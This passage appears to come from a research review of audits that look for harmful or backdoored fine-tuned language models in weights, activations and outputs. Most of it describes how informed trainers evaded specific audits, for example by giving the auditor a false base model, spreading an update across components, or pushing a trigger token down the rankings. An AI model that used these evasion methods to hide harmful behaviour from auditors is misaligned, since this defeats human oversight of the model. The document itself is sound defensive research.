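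The five-statistic baseline has a different weakness. It uses only two matrices from one layer and omits the directions of the update, which were the most useful features in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. In that paper's classifier, features comparing an adapter's singular directions with those of harmless adapters had, on average, 10 times the weight of features describing the spectrum's shape and 30 times the weight of features describing its size.

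Bao and colleagues' own method uses every component but weights each by its strength. When it compares an update with a reference matrix M, each component contributes σ(uᵀMv), its strength times its alignment with the reference. A component 1% as strong as the largest can therefore contribute at most 1% of what the largest would contribute if it were perfectly aligned. A single weak component would have little effect on the result, though many could add up if they all aligned with the reference.

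Detection was also weaker when harmful examples were rare. Against purely harmless training, AUROC was 0.72 with 1% harmful examples, 0.84 with 2% and 0.995 with 5%. In a more realistic test, harmful examples made up 0% to 10% of 10,000 examples from 13 useful sources, and the rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen, with the same reference models as before. So the method isn't limited to narrowly trained models, a limitation that earlier sections raised about other audits. However, the adapters still had only eight components per matrix, which left few low-energy components that could contain the harmful part of the update.

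### Other training methods and other kinds of harm

A detector may learn to recognize how a model was trained rather than whether it is harmful. *Spectral Geometry* provides the most extreme example. Its 38 adapters for one 3-billion-parameter Llama model included harmless ones from supervised fine-tuning and drifted ones from direct preference optimization with the preferences reversed. A classifier separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.00 on adapters made without training, by writing an activation direction directly into the weights.

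The paper interprets this as a systematic reversal that would lead a monitor to pass such adapters as safe. That interpretation has three problems. First, the new adapters didn't work. They produced incoherent text at every strength tested, and GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. Second, the paper describes every new adapter as scoring lower than every preference-trained one, which doesn't establish how the new adapters scored relative to the harmless ones. Third, all the harmless adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and all the trained harmful ones came from preference training, so the classifier could have reached 1.00 by telling the two training methods apart. The classifier also perfectly separated adapters trained on reversed harmlessness preferences from those trained on reversed helpfulness preferences, which share a training method, but that test set had only five adapters.

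Bao and colleagues had more success in moving from LoRA to full fine-tuning. With reference updates from LoRA adapters, their score still correlated strongly with the share of harmful data in fully fine-tuned models (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99). This is surprising because, in three of the four models, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages under LoRA was nearly orthogonal to the same difference under full fine-tuning (cosine similarities of 0.003 to 0.006).

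The measured overlap is small but well above chance. The query and value matrices of such a model have roughly 700 million entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00004, around a hundredth of the measured overlap. Because the score is a ratio, even a small overlap can put models in the right order if it is consistent. But a correct order doesn't show which components of the full update produced the overlap, or guarantee that a threshold set on adapters would work.

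The original score did poorly on a different harm, a backdoor that produces toxic answers. Its AUROC was 0.23, so backdoored models usually looked safer than clean ones. A low score from a detector built for one kind of harm is therefore no reason to trust a model on another. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the average AUROC to 0.72, with a range from 0.56 for OLMo to 0.99 for Qwen.

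### Whether detection gets harder in larger models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that a detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on a small model but poorly on a larger one. The detector measures the size of the update in each of 196 matrices, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of the results. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this number was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. For the 7B version, with 19 poisoned and four clean adapters, the AUROC was 0.645, and none of the other 18 statistics tested exceeded 0.70.

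The drop is real for this statistic, because poisoning raised its average by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the small model (1.5B) but by only a quarter of one in the large model (7B). In the large model, the training seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor's average success rate was 31% at 1.5B and 96% at 7B, so the drop didn't come from a weaker backdoor.

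The original perfect score also depended on a small gap between clean and poisoned adapters. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The paper reports that the gap is about ten times the spread of the clean adapters, but by its own figures the gap is about a third of that spread. Only four clean adapters were tested, so another one could easily have landed in the gap. Another adapter, trained with five poisoned examples, never acquired a working backdoor, but its value was 1.101, higher than the average for adapters trained with 20. The statistic seems to respond to poisoned data even when no backdoor results.

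Model size alone can't explain the failure, because the same statistic scored only 0.56 on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Four other statistics reached 1.00 there, but the test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten, if poisoned adapters can score either higher or lower than clean ones, and the paper tested 19 statistics. The threshold set at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

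Bao and colleagues found no comparable decline. Their method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters when 5% of the training examples were harmful, though with only three adapters per condition. They also trained new reference models for each size, and harmful compliance may leave a stronger trace than a backdoor taught by a few examples. The evidence supports recalibrating detectors for every base model, but it doesn't establish that harm is generally harder to detect in larger models.

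### What the collections leave out

The table shows what each detector reads and how much a weak component could change its score.

| Detector | What it reads | Effect of one weak component |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Singular values and entries of four matrices in one layer | Small |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | Singular values for each attention head | Small, through the summaries |
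| Sun and colleagues | Every entry of the query and value updates | Depends on what the network learned |
| Hurtado (weight measure) | First component's energy share | At most about its own energy share |
| *Token-Level Generalization* | Total size of the update in each matrix | Very small |
| *Spectral Geometry* | Singular values and the leading directions | Small, and its direction may not count |
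| Bao and colleagues | Alignment with reference updates | Proportional to strength and alignment |

None of these detectors discards the tail outright, but the high scores don't show how sensitive the detectors are to it, because none of the collections includes models whose harm is known to lie in the tail. Most of the adapters have only 8 or 16 components per matrix. The registry contains complete checkpoints, but in most of them the harmful change is a direct edit with one dominant component.

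Researchers build these collections by using a published backdoor dataset, a standard way of reversing preferences or a popular abliteration tool, or by downloading models already made with them. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore estimates how well the detector recognizes models made by those methods. If one in five harmful models in the world had its harm in weak components and a detector missed all of them, those misses would not lower its score on a collection that contained no such models.

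The way people publish models also affects which ones researchers collect. People who share an uncensored model usually label it so that others can find it. Someone who wanted to pass off a harmful model as an ordinary one would not label it, so researchers who search by label would miss it.

A detector can miss as much by reading the wrong matrices as by ignoring the tail. In *Token-Level Generalization*, poisoning enlarged the MLP updates by 2% to 3% on average and the attention updates by 0.4% to 1.4%. Replacing the outputs of the last MLP matrix with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time, cut the backdoor's success from 73% to as little as 3%. The same replacement for the value matrix never cut it below 47%. A detector that reads only query and value matrices would therefore have had access to little of the mechanism, however many components it used.

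That paper rejects the idea that backdoors make an update more concentrated, because several measures of concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64. But the entropy of the MLP updates scored 0.92 and was lower in poisoned adapters, which means their updates were more concentrated. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in attention matrices. Whether an auditor can detect the concentration seems to depend on which matrices and which measure they choose.

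A more direct test would need fully fine-tuned models whose harmful behavior survives the removal of their top components, and harmless models trained on similar amounts of data. Researchers could then measure how many of the harmful models each detector detects.

### When harmful models are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful models are, but the chance that an alarm is correct does. In Hurtado's collection, 61% of the models were uncensored. The share of harmful models on a public site could be far lower, particularly the share with backdoors. The table shows what would happen if a site scanned 10,000 models with a detector that catches 90% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, which is close to the combined audit's results on new model families.

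| Harmful models | Caught | Harmless models flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,100 (61%) | 5,490 | 390 | 93% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

If 1% of the models tested are harmful, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Showing that it is that low would take roughly 300 harmless test models with no false alarms. The registry test had 37, and the perfect score on Qwen 1.5B came from a test with four clean adapters.

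To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold so that the number of alarms equals the known number of backdoored adapters. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a site that hosts real uploads has to choose a threshold without knowing how many of them are harmful.

A second test can raise the share of alarms that are correct. If 1% of the models are harmful and the site applies another test with the same error rates to the 1,080 it flagged, 81 harmful and 99 harmless models remain flagged, so 45% of the alarms are correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which may not hold if both react to, say, aggressive merges. For refusal removal, the second test can simply be sending the model harmful requests. For a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the site would have to search for the trigger in all 1,080 models, 990 of which wouldn't have one.

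## Tests against trainers who know how the audit works

Few of the people who made the models in those collections were trying to evade a particular detector. Someone who wanted to hide a harmful model probably would, and could learn exactly what each audit measures because researchers publish their audits. Several groups have tested their own audits against trainers who know what the audit measures.

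### A model that passed both checkpoint measures

Hurtado trained one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to get past the registry audit, which combines a weight measure with an activation measure, and it passed on both. The first component held 29% of the energy on average, compared with nearly 100% in a direct edit. The activation measure, which normally falls from 1 toward 0 as refusal is removed, was 1.82. Yet a safety classifier judged the model's answers unsafe on all 20 test prompts. (With only 20 prompts, the true rate could be as low as 83%.)

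The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a math test, was 51%, against 57% for the base model, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. These results come from a single model, so the losses could be quite different in other models.

Hurtado concludes that getting past the audit takes deliberate effort, because the first component's share stayed high in the six Qwen models that became uncensored through ordinary full fine-tuning. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because the first component held so little energy in the ordinary fine-tune that Altaf measured.

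A share of 29% doesn't by itself show that the harm moved into the tail. The share can fall because the first component weakened or because the rest of the update grew, and in the second case the harmful component could still rank first. Hurtado didn't truncate the model to check whether the harm had moved.

An activation measure of 1.82 is also unusually high. The audit treats only low values as suspicious, but an auditor who questioned high ones too might have looked at this model more closely. A trainer who knew that high values were also checked could presumably aim for a value nearer 1.

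### A trigger that lost first place

The token-length audit in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* scores every vocabulary token at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's best score and reports the highest-scoring token. In this test, the trainer knew the formula and trained eight models, using four settings for each of two trigger phrases. The audit had recovered both triggers from the ordinary versions, but it recovered neither from these eight. The backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on normal prompts stayed at 88%.

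Even so, the trigger ranked first in at least one scanned place in each of the eight models, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. For one phrase, the trigger's overall rank was between 2nd and 8th, so a list of the top ten tokens would have included it. For the other, it was between 161st and 863rd.

The paper suggests reporting one candidate for each of the ten places in the normal scan, and says that this would have found the trigger in all eight models. That is doubtful for the first phrase, because the paper describes it as ranking first in layer 12, and the normal scan stops at layer 8. Nobody has measured how many false candidates a longer list would produce on clean models.

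Other kinds of informed trainers had mixed results. The audit still recovered the trigger from 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another, but from none of the 16 in a third. In the third test, evading the audit weakened or destroyed the backdoor in four models, but the backdoor still worked in the other 12.

### Weights, activations and outputs fail on different models

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several methods on the same backdoors, including versions of the backdoors designed to defeat particular methods. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word for the model that mentions whales after a code string. The activation method takes the difference between the two models' average activations on ordinary text, as Minder and colleagues do, and translates it with the J++-lens.

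| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Designed to hide from outputs and activations | Designed to hide from weights (first version) | Designed to hide from weights (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, with the J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (*Diff Mining*) | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

No method caught every evasive version, but the weight-based method missed different versions from the other two. The two versions that evaded it still mentioned whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others, so evading it barely weakened the trained behavior.

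An auditor who reads only the first ten words would miss the whale words at ranks 101 and 261. Those ranks are still much closer to the top of the list than the whale words' rank of 2,099 in the control model, so some trace of the behavior may remain. The results for outputs and activations could also exaggerate the failure, because the trainer hid the same words that were used to compute the score, and an auditor might have noticed other words connected with whales.

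These results support using both kinds of method, as Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend. However, Petrowitsch's team didn't build a model to evade both at once. Hurtado's model did get past a weight measure and an activation measure together, so an audit can fail even if it combines methods with different weaknesses.

Two other audits did somewhat better, although neither examines the update's components. *CANARY* (2026) looks for contaminated training data through changes in activations. Two of three attempts to evade it failed completely, and the third lowered its AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. The paper argues that the third attempt is self-defeating, because whatever limits detection also limits the lasting harm a trainer can install. That may be true of this audit, but it isn't true in general, since the backdoors in the trigger-reading experiment worked as well as before.

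*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for recurring phrases in a model's answers that the base model doesn't use. It still flagged 7 of 12 models from a trainer who knew roughly how the audit worked but didn't know its final rule. The attack's success rate fell in all 12 models, to below 60% in ten of them, so the paper doesn't claim that the audit can resist this trainer.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

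*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, in certain deep networks, even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power cannot detect some backdoors.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that these proofs apply to trainers who construct the weights or control other parts of the process directly, and don't cover someone who only adds poisoned examples to the training data. For poisoned data to install a backdoor, the model has to learn from labeled examples a rule for which inputs are triggers. An auditor with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn this way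 is also too hard for the trainer to install by poisoning.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was hard to learn, both accuracies were about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had largely memorized their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs.

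The reply is of limited help to an auditor because it assumes that they already have examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, the auditor had no such examples but knew the backdoor's fixed response in advance and searched for inputs that produced it. This worked for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but mostly failed at ten.

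Kaneko's argument doesn't depend on how the update's components rank by energy. If a backdoor came from poisoned data and was entirely in the low-energy tail, an auditor with enough labeled examples could still learn its trigger rule. But the argument doesn't show how to find that backdoor by examining the top components.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

All of these tests check whether a trainer can defeat a particular statistic. But repeated searches in early December 2026 found no published experiment that directly tests whether a trainer can move a behavior specifically into the components that a truncating audit discards.

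The lens comparison comes closest to testing this, because its weight-based method uses only the top four directions of each matrix. But Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't design either evasive version to push the whale behavior down the ranking, and they didn't test the discarded components. The token-length audit uses every component, so its failure doesn't show what truncation would miss.

The AuditBench models had learned to hide their habits in conversation, but nobody had trained them to resist truncation. They also use LoRA adapters, and *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, which describes the one-component experiment on these models, leaves open whether the method works on other kinds of fine-tuning.

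The outcome of such an experiment is hard to predict. The evasions above show that trainers can change what an audit measures and still keep the behavior, sometimes with no visible drawback. But the tail bound limits what weak components in any one matrix can do, and no one has measured how well a trainer could get around that limit by spreading the behavior over many matrices.

### Defenses, tried and untried

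A weight audit depends on having the right base model. In both cases Hurtado tested, a false base model defeated the audit without any further training. An honest mistake had a much smaller effect. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the original pretrained model instead of the instruction-tuned one it came from, the first component's share fell from 100% to 77%, and the audit still flagged the abliterated model.

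Hurtado therefore recommends that auditors reject any base model supplied by the uploader and get a verified copy. The publisher could sign a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, or special hardware could certify how the model was trained. Hurtado tested what happens without this protection but didn't test a working verification system. Auditors could also run the same audit on the claimed base model, but this is untested too. Neither safeguard would have caught the model that Hurtado trained to evade the audit, which seems to have passed even when compared with its true base.

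Researchers have tried combined checks more than any other defense. Weight and activation measures together did better than either alone on public models, and the lens comparison is a good reason to check outputs too. Since one trainer has evaded two measures at once, the auditor should also test behavior directly. Harmful requests would have exposed Hurtado's model at once, though they would not expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Hurtado also suggests measuring whether the model internally recognizes a request as harmful, which is separate from whether it refuses, but no one has tried this on the evasive model.

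The absolute cutoff described earlier, which keeps every component above a fixed strength, seems to be untested as an audit. The closest method is the noise cutoff that Abro and Tahir use to repair fine-tuned models, but it rises as the whole update gets larger, so it sets no fixed limit on what the discarded part can do. Hurtado tested a weight measure that is "absolute" in the different sense that it doesn't need to be standardized on a group of models. Its balanced accuracy on new model families was 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the standard audit.

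The trigger-reading experiments give reason to distrust any rule based on the size of weight changes. Earlier versions of that audit used such rules to choose which layers to read. According to the abstract, three of these rules were broken, but the experiments broke two and brought the third within 4% of its limit. One of the rules also failed on clean models whose training recipe differed from the auditor's, because their weight changes were too small everywhere.

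An absolute cutoff on singular values has an advantage over those rules because a trainer who keeps a component below the cutoff also limits the effect that component can have in that matrix. The size of a layer's overall change is weak evidence of whether the layer contains the trigger. However, the cutoff doesn't make the components it keeps easier to interpret.

The most direct way to check for harm in the tail is to add only the discarded components to the base model and test how it behaves. Sun and Troitskii did this for ordinary shortcuts, in the control that kept only the weakest components. They call direct tests of the top and bottom components their most important next step, and also want to apply the approach to safety-related fine-tuning.

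Researchers have tried only part of this check on planted harm. The *ProjLens* experiments removed top components from only one matrix at a time, in models whose trainers didn't know about the test.

As with ordinary truncation, an auditor who runs the full check needs a harmless fine-tune cut the same way for comparison. They also have to test the complete model, because a behavior that depends on both the top and the tail won't appear with either alone.
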